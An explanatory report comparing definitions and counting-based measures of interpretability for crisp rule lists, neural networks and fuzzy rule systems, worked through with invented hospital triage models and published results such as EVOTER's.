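# How interpretability is defined for rule-based systems and for black-box models, and where each definition falls short

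## What are rule systems, black-box models and interpretability?

Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand a machine-learning model or its outputs. It matters most when a model helps make decisions about people, such as bail, credit or medical treatment, because the people affected may want reasons and engineers want to find faults that a test score does not reveal. Researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1990s. Two groups use the term for their goal but start from different kinds of model. Builders of rule systems produce short collections of if-then statements and ask whether a person can read the whole collection. Researchers who study neural networks usually start with a model that nobody can read and ask why it gave a particular output.

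### Features, classifiers and rules

A feature is one recorded property of a case, such as a patient's age. A classifier takes all of a case's feature values and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "admit" or "discharge". In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) write this as a function κ from the feature space (every possible combination of feature values) to the set of classes. κ therefore assigns exactly one class to every possible patient, including kinds of patient that no hospital has yet seen.

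A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this class", where a condition is a single test such as "temperature above 38". In a crisp rule each condition is either true or false. (Fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree, need a separate treatment.) The following classifier is invented, and no hospital uses it. It will serve as a running example under the name Model 1:

- IF fever AND over 65, THEN admit.
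- IF low oxygen, THEN admit.
- OTHERWISE discharge.

Model 1 has two rules and three conditions. Its last line is a default rule, which has no conditions and applies when no other rule does. The rule count usually excludes it. With three yes/no features there are only eight kinds of patient, so a table can list the model's output for every kind.

| Fever | Over 65 | Low oxygen | Rules that apply | Output |
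|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | default | discharge |
| yes | no | no | default | discharge |
| no | yes | no | default | discharge |
| yes | yes | no | first | admit |
| no | no | yes | second | admit |
| yes | no | yes | second | admit |
| no | yes | yes | second | admit |
| yes | yes | yes | first and second | admit |

Read this way, Model 1 is a rule set, in which each rule stands alone and several may apply to one patient. Two rules apply in the bottom row, which is harmless because they agree. But if someone added the rule "IF under 40, THEN discharge", a 30-year-old with low oxygen would get both classes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that a rule set with such a clash no longer defines a classification function. They also note that checking the recorded cases is not enough to rule out clashes, since two rules that never apply to the same recorded patient may both apply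 to a future one.

The builder can settle clashes between rules with a tie-break, such as giving each rule a weight, or by turning the set into a rule list. A rule list runs in order (if, else if, else), and the first rule that applies determines the outcome. The 30-year-old stays in hospital if the low-oxygen rule comes before the new one, and goes home if it comes after. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that nobody can read a rule in a list independently of the rules above it. For example, when "IF under 40, THEN discharge" is third in the list, its condition is really "under 40 and with normal oxygen".

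Papers do not always distinguish rule sets from rule lists. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) describes a method that breeds rule systems by simulated evolution. It calls them rule sets, but in some experiments only the first rule that applies takes effect, which makes the result a rule list in the sense used here. The paper also reports that the default rule often ends up holding the most common action, with the other rules covering the exceptions. A default can therefore decide a large share of cases even though it contains no reason for the decision.

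Published rule lists can be almost as small as Model 1. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The CORELS algorithm found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. On those data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors.

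### Why a fully visible network can still be a black box

COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if the company published it. She distinguishes this kind of black box from a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and publishing the second kind would not make it interpretable.

A neural network shows why. It consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that returns 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. A single unit with a threshold can reproduce Model 1 exactly if its inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no, fever and "over 65" each have a weight of 1, low oxygen has a weight of 2, and the threshold is 1.5. Fever alone gives a sum of 1, so the patient goes home. Fever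 in a patient over 65 gives 2, as does low oxygen alone, so the patient stays in either case.

Weights of 0.83, 0.91 and 1.70 with a threshold of 1.2 give the same eight outputs, and training is more likely to produce numbers like these. A reader can see all four numbers but has to try cases to discover that fever and age matter only in combination.

A black-box model is one whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow by reading them. A person can check all eight combinations of three yes/no features in a minute or two, but thirty features give more than a billion combinations. In a real network, units also feed into other units through many layers, so a weight in the middle multiplies a quantity that doctors and engineers have no word for. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, has 62 million parameters, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang,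 Tiňo and colleagues, 2020). Someone could read them all and be no closer to knowing why the network labelled a photograph as it did.

On this definition, a model's type alone doesn't determine whether it is interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a strict test called simulatability, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses essentially the same test. Model 1 passes whether it is written as rules or as a single unit. An unwieldy rule list fails, and Lipton argues that it may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

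For Zhang and colleagues, interpretability depends on whether someone can give the explanation in terms people understand, not on size. They therefore count even the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, though they grant that it might overwhelm a developer. By their definition, a set of ten thousand plainly worded medical rules is interpretable, while by Lipton's test it is a black box. The field's most quoted definitions are loose enough to allow both positions.

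### Two general definitions and what they leave open

Interpretability has two standard definitions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) started from a dictionary entry and defined it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) used Biran and Cotton's definition, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Later authors, including Shahrzad and colleagues, often quote this with "a human" in place of "an observer".

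Suppose two nurses work with Model 1. One has read the model's three lines, and the other knows nothing about it except a single printout, "admitted because of low oxygen". Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition cannot settle whether Model 1 is interpretable to the second nurse, because it does not specify what someone must explain or present.

Miller defines the interpretability of a model, but "a decision" in the definition can mean one particular decision or any decision the model might make. The wording suggests the first reading, which fits Miller's interest in everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened. The second nurse understands the cause of one decision but does not know what the model would do with a feverish 80-year-old whose oxygen is normal.

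Doshi-Velez and Kim do draw the distinction later, for another purpose. In a list of ways tasks may differ, they separate knowing which patterns are present in general, such as the features that govern how galaxies form, from knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as a loan rejection. They expect knowledge of general patterns to matter for science and for detecting bias, and knowledge of the reasons for a specific decision to matter when someone needs a justification.

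Researchers who build rule systems apply the term "interpretability" to the whole model, and commonly measure it by counting rules and conditions. Researchers on neural networks often apply it to a single output, which they explain with attributions, numbers that represent how much each feature contributed. Few authors say which of the two they mean, and Guidotti and colleagues found that the works in their survey specified it only implicitly.

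People in the same profession also define interpretability differently. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) studied people who work with language software in companies and universities. In 10 of 15 interviews, participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, regardless of its output in a given case.

### Whole-model and per-instance explanation

A whole-model explanation, usually called "global" in the literature, describes how a model behaves over all its inputs. A per-instance explanation, usually called "local", accounts for one output for one input. Guidotti and colleagues say a person has a global explanation when they can follow the entire reasoning that leads to all the possible outcomes, and a local one when they understand only the reasons for a specific decision. In their formal version, the procedure that explains an outcome takes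 a particular record x as one of its inputs, unlike the procedure that explains a model.

The whole-model explanation of Model 1 is the model's three lines. The per-instance explanation for a 70-year-old with a fever and normal oxygen is "fever and over 65". This is correct and sufficient for this patient, but it doesn't show that low oxygen alone would also have led to admission. Zhang and colleagues add a middle category, semi-local explanation, which covers a group of similar inputs, and treat the differences between the categories as a matter of degree.

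### Surrogates and fidelity

When a model is too complex to serve as its own explanation, researchers can fit a simpler one to imitate it. Such an imitation is a surrogate model. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave an early example. Their algorithm, TREPAN, puts queries to a neural network and uses the answers to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from top to bottom reads as a rule. (Shahrzad and colleagues use "surrogate" for something else, a model that stands in for the task while the rules evolve.)

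Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. It is accuracy measured against that model's outputs instead of the true answers, so a perfect copy of a bad model has perfect fidelity. Fidelity also depends on how common each kind of case is, so a figure means little unless the population is stated. For example, the surrogate "admit if oxygen is low, otherwise discharge" agrees with Model 1 on seven of the eight rows in the table, a fidelity of 87.5% if all rows are equally common. The two disagree on patients who are feverish, over 65 and have normal oxygen. In a hospital where 30 of every 100 patients fit that description, the surrogate's fidelity is 70%.

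Rudin argues that a surrogate for a black box cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original and make it unnecessary. For example, Model 1 matches the single unit with weights 0.83, 0.91 and 1.70 on every input, so a hospital could replace the unit with the rules. Where no small exact equivalent is available, some explanations are wrong. At 90% agreement, one in ten is wrong, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of them.

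A surrogate with high fidelity can also misrepresent how the black-box model reaches its outputs, because fidelity measures only how closely the two models' outputs agree. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history and does not explicitly use race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that predicts from race might reproduce most of the model's outputs but would give a false account of how the model produced them.

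A surrogate can imitate the whole model or only its behaviour near one input. The widely used method LIME does the latter. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) notes that rule-based surrogates for a whole model are often too crude or too complex to help, and that purely local ones never combine into a substitute for the whole model.

### Interpretable, explainable, transparent

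Authors use these three words in contradictory ways. Shahrzad and colleagues define explainability as interpretability with transparency. In their usage, Model 1 is explainable, while a neural network with after-the-fact explanations is at best interpretable. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the words in nearly the opposite way. They treat interpretability, which they also call transparency, as a passive property of the model's design, and explainability as what someone does to clarify a model, including one that is not interpretable. Miller uses interpretability and explainability to mean the same thing.

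Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, make yet another distinction, in which interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability concerns the model's connection to knowledge of the field. If the features of Model 1 were renamed x₁, x₂ and x₃, the model would still be interpretable in their sense but no longer explainable.

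The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) pointed out that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still found no consensus on how the two concepts relate.

From here on, this report uses *interpretability* in Doshi-Velez and Kim's broad sense and specifies whether it applies to a whole model or a single output. A *transparent* model, the opposite of a black-box model, is one whose workings a person can follow by reading them. *Explainable* appears only where a named author uses it, in that author's sense.

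## How is the interpretability of crisp rules measured by counting?

Researchers who count rules and conditions assume that, because readers can see the whole model, a longer model takes more work to understand. In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues found that some researchers approximated a model's complexity by counting its rules, conditions or tree levels, and that nobody had tested how long people need to understand an explanation. Such experiments now exist, but counting is still common. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* compared triage rules written by language models with the rules a clinical system already used, and scored interpretability by counting the conditions and rule blocks in the code.

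### The counts, worked out on Model 1

Model 1 admits patients who have a fever and are over 65, admits patients with low oxygen, and discharges everyone else. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) lists the measures that researchers most often apply to such a model, including the number of rules, number of features, maximum rule length and overlap between rules. The table gives these and two related measures, counting each of the eight kinds of patient as one case.

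| Measure | Definition | Model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | rules in the model, without the default | 2 |
| Rule length | conditions in one rule | 2 and 1 |
| Condition count | sum of all the rule lengths | 3 |
| Features used | different features that appear in the conditions | 3 |
| Coverage | share of cases to which at least one rule applies | 5/8 |
| Overlap rate | share of one rule's cases to which another rule also applies | 1/2 and 1/4 |

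*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) defines the complexity of rule sets of this form, "(A and B) or C", as their condition count. A condition that appears in two rules counts twice. Adding the rule "IF low oxygen AND fever, THEN admit" would raise the condition count to 5, although the number of features used would stay at 3 and no patient's outcome would change.

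Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) define overlap rate in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*. The first rule of Model 1 applies to two kinds of patient and the second to four. Both rules apply to one of these kinds, so the overlap rate is 1/2 for the first rule and 1/4 for the second. Antony and colleagues compute the rate on recorded cases, so it depends on which patients a hospital has seen. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a second kind of overlap, in which rules have identical or very similar conditions. Model 1 has no overlap of this kind.

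### How learning algorithms keep a model small

A learning algorithm can use these counts while it searches for rules. Suppose Model 1's outputs are correct and all eight kinds of patient are equally common. Four candidate models then compare as follows.

| Candidate | Conditions | Errors in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Always admit | 0 | 3 |
| Admit if oxygen is low | 1 | 1 |
| Admit if fever and over 65 | 2 | 3 |
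| Model 1 | 3 | 0 |

One method penalises size by having the algorithm minimise errors + λ × conditions, where λ is the penalty for each condition. At λ = 0.4, Model 1 has the lowest score, 1.2, but at λ = 0.6 the low-oxygen rule has the lowest, 1.6. CORELS, the algorithm that found Rudin's arrest list, uses this sort of penalty to limit the length of its lists, according to Krishnamoorthy's comparison of learners, *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026).

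A hard limit is easier to explain to the model's users. Chiu sets a maximum rule length and a maximum condition count before the search starts. Antony and colleagues cap the number of rules, their length and their overlap, set a minimum accuracy for each rule, then look for the set that covers the most cases. A limit of two conditions excludes Model 1 and makes the low-oxygen rule the best of the four.

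An algorithm can also treat size as a second objective alongside accuracy. It then returns several models, called the Pareto front, none of which is worse than another on both counts. "Admit if fever and over 65" is not on the front, because the low-oxygen rule is both shorter and more accurate. The other three candidates are, and a person has to decide how many extra errors to accept for a shorter model. Using a fixed penalty means making that decision in advance. It also means optimizing a weighted sum, and Chiu points out that weighted sums can never reach some points on a front that bends inwards.

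Shahrzad and colleagues propose adding size as a second objective in future work on EVOTER, their evolutionary method. In their experiments, EVOTER instead kept rule sets short by deleting redundant conditions and excluding from the next generation any rule that had never applied to a case.

### AIC and BIC as stand-ins for interpretability

Shahrzad and colleagues accept that nobody can easily quantify interpretability, since that would mean quantifying psychological processes. Simplicity is easy to count, but taken alone it favours a model with no conditions. They therefore turned to two scores that statisticians use to choose between models, both of which combine size with performance. Because all the models in their comparison are transparent to begin with, they treat the scores as proxies for interpretability:

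AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of cases, and L is the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed outcomes. A lower score is better. For EVOTER, k is the number of conditions. Each condition adds 2 points to the AIC score and ln n points to the BIC score, or 5.0 for 150 cases and 9.2 for 10,299.

The second term has to be adjusted for crisp rule models, which give the chosen class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A single mistake makes L zero, and zero has no logarithm. Shahrzad and colleagues replace the zero with 10⁻¹⁵, whose logarithm is about −34.5. Each mistake then adds about 69 points to either score, as much as 34.5 conditions add to AIC.

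Suppose Model 1 is wrong about two of 100 recorded patients. Its AIC is 2 × 3 + 2 × 69, or 144. Deleting the fever rule lowers the AIC by 4 points, but each additional error adds 69, so the rule is worth keeping if it prevents at least one more error than it causes. If the substitute for zero had been 10⁻³, each error would have added about 14 points, as much as seven conditions. How these scores weigh accuracy against simplicity therefore depends on a number that the researchers chose to avoid a logarithm of zero.

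The penalty for size also has little to do with readers. It is meant to prevent models from fitting noise in the data. BIC penalizes 35 conditions by 175 points on a data set of 150 cases and by 323 points on one of 10,299, though a person has the same 35 conditions to read in both cases.

### EVOTER against other transparent models

Shahrzad and colleagues compared EVOTER with three standard methods. Naive Bayes describes each feature within each class by a mean and a standard deviation, and they counted each of these numbers as a parameter. For decision trees, they counted the decision nodes, where the tree tests a feature. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, so they added up the decision nodes in all of them.

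The data came from the UCI repository, a public collection of test problems. They covered 150 iris flowers, 561 breast tumours, and 10,299 smartphone recordings of people walking, sitting or lying down. The recordings came in two versions, one with 561 summary features and one with 1,152 raw measurements. Each method was trained on a random 70% of the cases and tested on the remaining 30%, and the figures are averages over ten repetitions.

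| Data | Measure | EVOTER | Decision tree | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| | Parameters | 5 | 50 | 525 | 24 |
| | AIC | 83 | 100 | 1,085 | 532 |
| | BIC | 98 | 252 | 2,666 | 604 |
| Breast cancer | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| | Parameters | 5 | 127 | 2,014 | 120 |
| | AIC | 795 | 1,111 | 4,574 | 2,589 |
| | BIC | 816 | 1,662 | 13,322 | 3,110 |
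| Activity, summary features | Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| | Parameters | 35 | 262,143 | 41,184,451 | 6,732 |
| | AIC | 28,580 | 552,635 | 82,388,229 | 189,059 |
| | BIC | 29,025 | 2,450,499 | 380,555,502 | 237,797 |
| Activity, raw measurements | Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| | Parameters | 61 | 2,097,151 | 587,779,267 | 13,824 |
| | AIC | 49,871 | 4,250,289 | 1,175,600,063 | 196,957 |
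| | BIC | 50,126 | 19,433,248 | 5,431,005,623 | 297,040 |

EVOTER's accuracy was within 0.01 of the best method's in every comparison, and Shahrzad and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between EVOTER and the random forest. Its rule sets were also by far the smallest models. On the iris data, the Pareto front consists of EVOTER (5 conditions, accuracy 0.99) and the decision tree (50 nodes, accuracy 1.00).

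The AIC scores are less informative than they look, because they measure almost entirely error for EVOTER and almost entirely size for the decision tree. On the activity data with summary features, EVOTER scores 28,580 points, of which 70 come from its 35 conditions and the rest from its mistakes. A rule set twice as long with the same accuracy would score only 0.2% higher. The decision tree scores 552,635 points, of which 524,286 come from its nodes.

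The tree sizes look wrong. The figures 127, 262,143 and 2,097,151 equal 2⁷ − 1, 2¹⁸ − 1 and 2²¹ − 1, the numbers of decision nodes in completely full trees of 7, 18 and 21 levels. A tree trained on about 7,200 recordings cannot have 262,143 useful splits, since every useful split has to separate at least one recording from the others. Shahrzad and colleagues probably calculated how many nodes trees of those depths could hold instead of counting the nodes they had, and the forest totals probably have the same fault. EVOTER's rule sets may well still be the smallest, but the table does not establish that they are smaller by several orders of magnitude.

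### One case or the whole rule base

The condition count describes a whole model, but a nurse checking one patient's result doesn't need the whole model. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) defines the complexity of a rule system at two levels. Local complexity is the number of conditions in the rule that applies to a case, and global complexity is the number of rules together with the complexity of each. Model 1 has a global complexity of two rules and three conditions. Its local complexity is 2 for a feverish 70-year-old with normal oxygen and 1 for a 40-year-old with low oxygen. Krishnamoorthy similarly distinguishes the number of conditions auditors must read to check the complete model from the number an average prediction uses.

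These two numbers can differ widely. A full decision tree with nine levels of yes/no tests contains 512 paths, each equivalent to a rule with nine conditions. Every patient follows exactly one path, so anyone can check a result with nine tests. The whole rule base has 4,608 conditions. To find out whether the model ever outputs "discharge" for a patient with low oxygen, a person would have to look through every rule with that output. Yuan and colleagues think a list of more than about ten rules can already be daunting.

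The same gap appears on a smaller scale in one of EVOTER's own rule sets, which recommends one of two treatments to prevent heart failure. The set had 47 rules, including the default. Shahrzad and colleagues deleted the rules that had not applied to any of 300 patients, which left 29, and on average only four of these applied to a given patient. They call the shorter set functionally equivalent to the original. This is true for those 300 patients, but a deleted rule might apply to a different patient.

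Local complexity is misleading when the default rule decides. Model 1 discharges a patient with no fever and normal oxygen because neither rule applies. The default rule has no conditions, so the local complexity is 0. But to confirm the result, someone has to find a failed condition in every rule, which takes two checks in Model 1 and hundreds in a rule base with hundreds of rules.

Antony and colleagues tested existing learners on 12 data sets and found that the rules covered on average only 35% of the test cases for IDS and 31% for RIPPER, leaving about two thirds to the default. A third learner, DefragTrees, covered far more cases, but on seven of the 12 data sets its longest rules had eight or more conditions. A model may therefore have a low condition count only because its rules leave most cases to the default.

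### What counts as one condition

Counting conditions requires deciding what a single condition may contain. In EVOTER, a condition can compare a feature with a constant or with another feature. It can also multiply features by coefficients, raise them to powers, or use their values from earlier moments. In one experiment, EVOTER learned to balance a pole on a moving cart with a single rule. If 0.11 × velocity³ is less than 0.87 × the angle of the pole, the cart goes left, and otherwise it goes right. This comparison counts as one condition, the same as a simple check for fever.

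Shahrzad and colleagues regard the richer language as an advantage because it makes rule sets shorter. They have a good case for the cart. A four-level decision tree, which can only test one feature at a time against a threshold, produced a blocky approximation of the same boundary, and an engineer would learn more from the formula. But the richer language also biases the table's comparison in favour of the rules. Every mean and standard deviation in naive Bayes is counted, while the cart rule counts as one condition even though it contains two coefficients and an exponent. One of EVOTER's heart-failure rules has a condition that compares a patient's age with 0.97 times the platelet count, and this counts the same as a condition that a doctor would recognise.

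Even basic counts can be hard to reconcile. Shahrzad and colleagues report that EVOTER's rule sets for the raw activity measurements averaged 61 conditions and 142 features. If each condition compares at most two features, 61 conditions can use at most 122, so they must have counted at least one of these differently.

Naming a compound condition can shorten a model. If "high risk" means "fever and over 65, or low oxygen", Model 1 becomes "IF high risk, THEN admit", which has one rule and one condition. A neural network can likewise be written as "IF the network's output is above 0.5, THEN admit". Some compound names do help. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, and doctors use it as a single quantity. But a name saves the reader work only if the reader already knows the concept, which the condition count doesn't measure. The 2025 formalisation by Guidotti and colleagues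 includes the complexity of each condition in its general definition, with examples such as a weighted sum of age and blood pressure, but its summary measure of local complexity is just the number of conditions.

The format affects the count even when every condition is a yes/no test. Model 1 can be written as a tree that tests oxygen first, then fever, then age, and gives the same eight outputs. The tree has three decision nodes, so its size is 3 by the method of Shahrzad and colleagues. Krishnamoorthy adds up the conditions along every path, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9.

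Some rules add to the count without affecting any output. Shahrzad and colleagues print a list of 16 rules, with 28 conditions in total, for predicting a patient's blood pressure. The first rule that applies determines the prediction. The third rule predicts low pressure whenever the current mean is below 72.75. The twelfth and sixteenth rules require the same thing plus a further condition, so they are never the first to apply. The sixth rule makes the seventh redundant in the same way. Deleting the seventh, twelfth and sixteenth rules would cut the condition count from 28 to 22 without changing any prediction.

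### Order and votes

The condition count also leaves out the exceptions that each rule in a rule list inherits from the rules above it. A list of 20 rules with two conditions each has a condition count of 40, but rewriting every rule to stand alone would take up to 420 conditions, because each rule would have to repeat the conditions of all the rules above it. The last rule would repeat 38.

Rule sets avoid this problem but need a way to combine rules that apply to the same case. Suppose each rule in Model 1 gives a patient one point and the hospital admits only patients with more than 1.5 points. Both rules must now apply, so the model admits one kind of patient instead of five, even though the rules and the condition count have not changed. The 2025 formalisation includes the voting scheme in its formula for a rule model's output but not in its measure of complexity.

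Voting is common in practice. RuleFit, a widely used method, gives each rule a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights of all the rules that apply. Krishnamoorthy refitted it on five data sets and found that between 7 and 19 rules applied to an average case, and at most 35 applied to any one case. In a model that classifies crabs, two rules applied to 38 crabs each, and 36 of those crabs were the same. One rule had a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17, so a reader could not tell from either rule alone how the model classified the crabs they shared.

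*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found similar conflicts by searching learned rule sets for rules that can apply to the same case but give different outputs. Among pairs of rules with different outputs, almost all overlapped in sets from the program Boomer, and about half did in sets from another program, Orange. The problem also affects rules that predict a probability. In *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, a rule's risk estimate is the share of its patients who returned to intensive care, if no other rule applies. When several apply, each may give a different risk, and the traditional ways of combining them make the individual rules harder to interpret.

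### Why researchers still count

Many of these objections are weaker when the models share one rule language. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) counts terms only for models that can be written in a comparable rule form. It also reports what share of the terms involve a single condition or a single feature. This share is interpreted together with the term count, since a model made entirely of one-condition rules can still be very long.

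Counting also takes almost no time, and two laboratories that count the same rules by the same convention will get the same number. A learning algorithm can check the size of every candidate it considers, which may be thousands in one run, whereas a test with human readers might take weeks for a handful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort it demands, but the formulas it reviews, which researchers use in practice, still measure various notions of size.

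Krishnamoorthy concedes that such counts measure an auditor's workload, not how difficult a condition is or how well the reader knows the subject. They also leave out presentation. Yuan and colleagues found that people answered questions about the same rule set much faster, and no less accurately, when each feature had its own column. A rule set with 10 conditions is still very likely to be easier to read than one with 60 in the same language, if both cover similar shares of cases and combine their rules in the same way. But Krishnamoorthy's own method averaged 72 conditions over 12 data sets and RuleFit averaged 78, a difference too small to show which is easier to understand.

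## Why is counting rules not enough for fuzzy systems?

A crisp condition such as "temperature above 38" states its threshold, so a reader can apply the rule as written. In a fuzzy condition such as "temperature is high", the numbers that define "high" are stored in a separate part of the model, and changing them can change the outputs even when the rules stay the same. Researchers on fuzzy systems therefore count rules and conditions, as other rule builders do, but also ask whether the numbers match what the words mean.

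### Membership functions and firing strength

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 as a mathematical model of vague words. An ordinary set either contains a value or does not, while a fuzzy set contains it to some degree between 0 and 1. The fuzzy set's membership function is the curve that gives this degree for every value.

Model 2 is another invented hospital system. It rates how urgently a patient needs a bed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

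- IF fever AND older, THEN urgency is 0.9.
- IF oxygen is low, THEN urgency is 0.8.
- IF temperature is normal AND oxygen is normal, THEN urgency is 0.1.

The system has three rules and five conditions. Membership in "fever" rises linearly from 0 at 37 °C to 1 at 39 °C. Membership in "older" rises from 0 at age 50 to 1 at age 75, and membership in "low oxygen" falls from 1 at a saturation of 90% to 0 at 96%. Membership in "normal" is one minus membership in the opposite set.

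Suppose a 65-year-old patient arrives with a temperature of 38.2 °C and an oxygen saturation of 94%. The temperature counts as fever to degree (38.2 − 37)/2 = 0.6 and as normal to degree 0.4. The patient counts as older to degree 0.6. The oxygen saturation counts as low to degree 1/3 and as normal to degree 2/3.

A rule's firing strength is the degree to which the whole rule applies. Model 2 calculates it by multiplying the memberships of the rule's conditions, a common choice, though some systems take the smallest membership instead. The fever rule fires at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the low-oxygen rule at 0.33, and the normal rule at 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27.

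### From firing strengths to an output

Model 2 is a Takagi-Sugeno system, in which each rule's conclusion is a number or a formula. *FRULER* (2015), a method for learning such rules by simulated evolution, gives the standard way to combine them, which is an average weighted by firing strength:

output = Σ (firing strength × conclusion) / Σ firing strength

| Rule | Firing strength | Conclusion | Product |
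|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and older | 0.360 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
| Low oxygen | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.267 |
| Normal temperature and oxygen | 0.267 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| Total | 0.960 | | 0.617 |

The patient's urgency is 0.617/0.960, or 0.64. Suppose the fever set is moved up by half a degree, so that membership rises from 0 at 37.5 °C to 1 at 39.5 °C. The same temperature is now fever to degree 0.35 and normal to degree 0.65, the three firing strengths become 0.21, 0.33 and 0.43, and the urgency drops to 0.51. If the hospital admits everyone above 0.6, the patient now goes home. Model 2 still has three rules and five conditions, and the printed rules are identical in both versions.

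In a Mamdani system the conclusions are words too, such as "urgency is high". According to MathWorks' software documentation, *Mamdani and Sugeno Fuzzy Inference Systems*, each rule produces a fuzzy set, and the system merges these sets into one and then turns it into a number ("defuzzifies" it). *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* (2019) points out that Takagi-Sugeno systems can skip this last step because their output is already a number.

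Model 2 becomes a Mamdani system if "high urgency" rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across the scale, "low urgency" is its mirror image, the fever and low-oxygen rules lead to "high", and the normal rule leads to "low". A common procedure cuts off each rule's output set at the rule's firing strength, keeps the higher curve at each point, and takes the balance point of the area underneath. With the original fever set, this gives the patient an urgency of 0.53. The fever rule cuts "high urgency" off at 0.36 and the low-oxygen rule cuts it off at 0.33, so the second curve lies entirely under the first. The low-oxygen rule therefore contributes nothing to the result, which nobody could tell from the rules.

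MathWorks describes Mamdani rule bases as more intuitive, and *FRULER* acknowledges that Takagi-Sugeno rules are harder to follow in words, especially when the conclusions are formulas. Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014) observe in *Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs* that the method of combining rules also affects interpretability, and they knew of no measure that accounted for it.

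### Complexity and meaning

*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) sorts existing interpretability measures by whether they assess complexity or semantics, and by whether they apply to the rule base or to the fuzzy sets it uses.

| | Rule base | Fuzzy sets |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of fuzzy sets, number of features |
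| Semantics | Consistency, number of rules firing at once, transparent rule structure, closeness to the process modelled | Coverage, normality, distinguishability, memberships that add up to about 1, closeness to reference sets |

The top row is structural interpretability and the bottom row is semantic interpretability. Gacto and colleagues found that most published work used the top row, and that no measure in the bottom row had wide acceptance. Four of the semantic requirements come up most often:

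- Coverage: every possible value belongs to at least one set to a degree above 0.
- Normality: every set reaches a membership of 1 somewhere.
- Distinguishability: the sets for different words differ clearly enough to deserve different words.
- Consistency: rules with similar conditions have similar conclusions.

Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2025), in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, list several ways to quantify distinguishability. One looks for the highest point at which two sets A and B overlap:

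P(A, B) = max over x of min(μ_A(x), μ_B(x))

Here μ_A(x) is the degree to which x belongs to A, and lower values of P are better. Model 2's "fever" and "normal" curves cross at 38 °C, where both are 0.5, so P is 0.5. Two identical sets would score 1. If both curves are continuous, a score of 0 would leave some temperature that is neither fever nor normal to any degree, and coverage would fail. A designer therefore has to balance the requirements.

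### Deriving the constraints from the words

Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005) argue in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables* that a person should be able to estimate how a fuzzy system behaves from its rules alone, and that a system that fails this test is just another black box. They wanted to derive the requirements on fuzzy sets from the meanings of the words that label them, rather than from the rules of thumb about shape and overlap that earlier researchers had used.

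Their starting point is that people know how words relate even when they know none of the numbers. "Small" comes before "medium", and whatever is small is also "at most medium". Let S be the function that assigns a fuzzy set to each word. The words are interpretable, relative to a chosen list of relations, if every relation R between words has a counterpart Q that holds between their sets:

if R(u, v), then Q(S(u), S(v))

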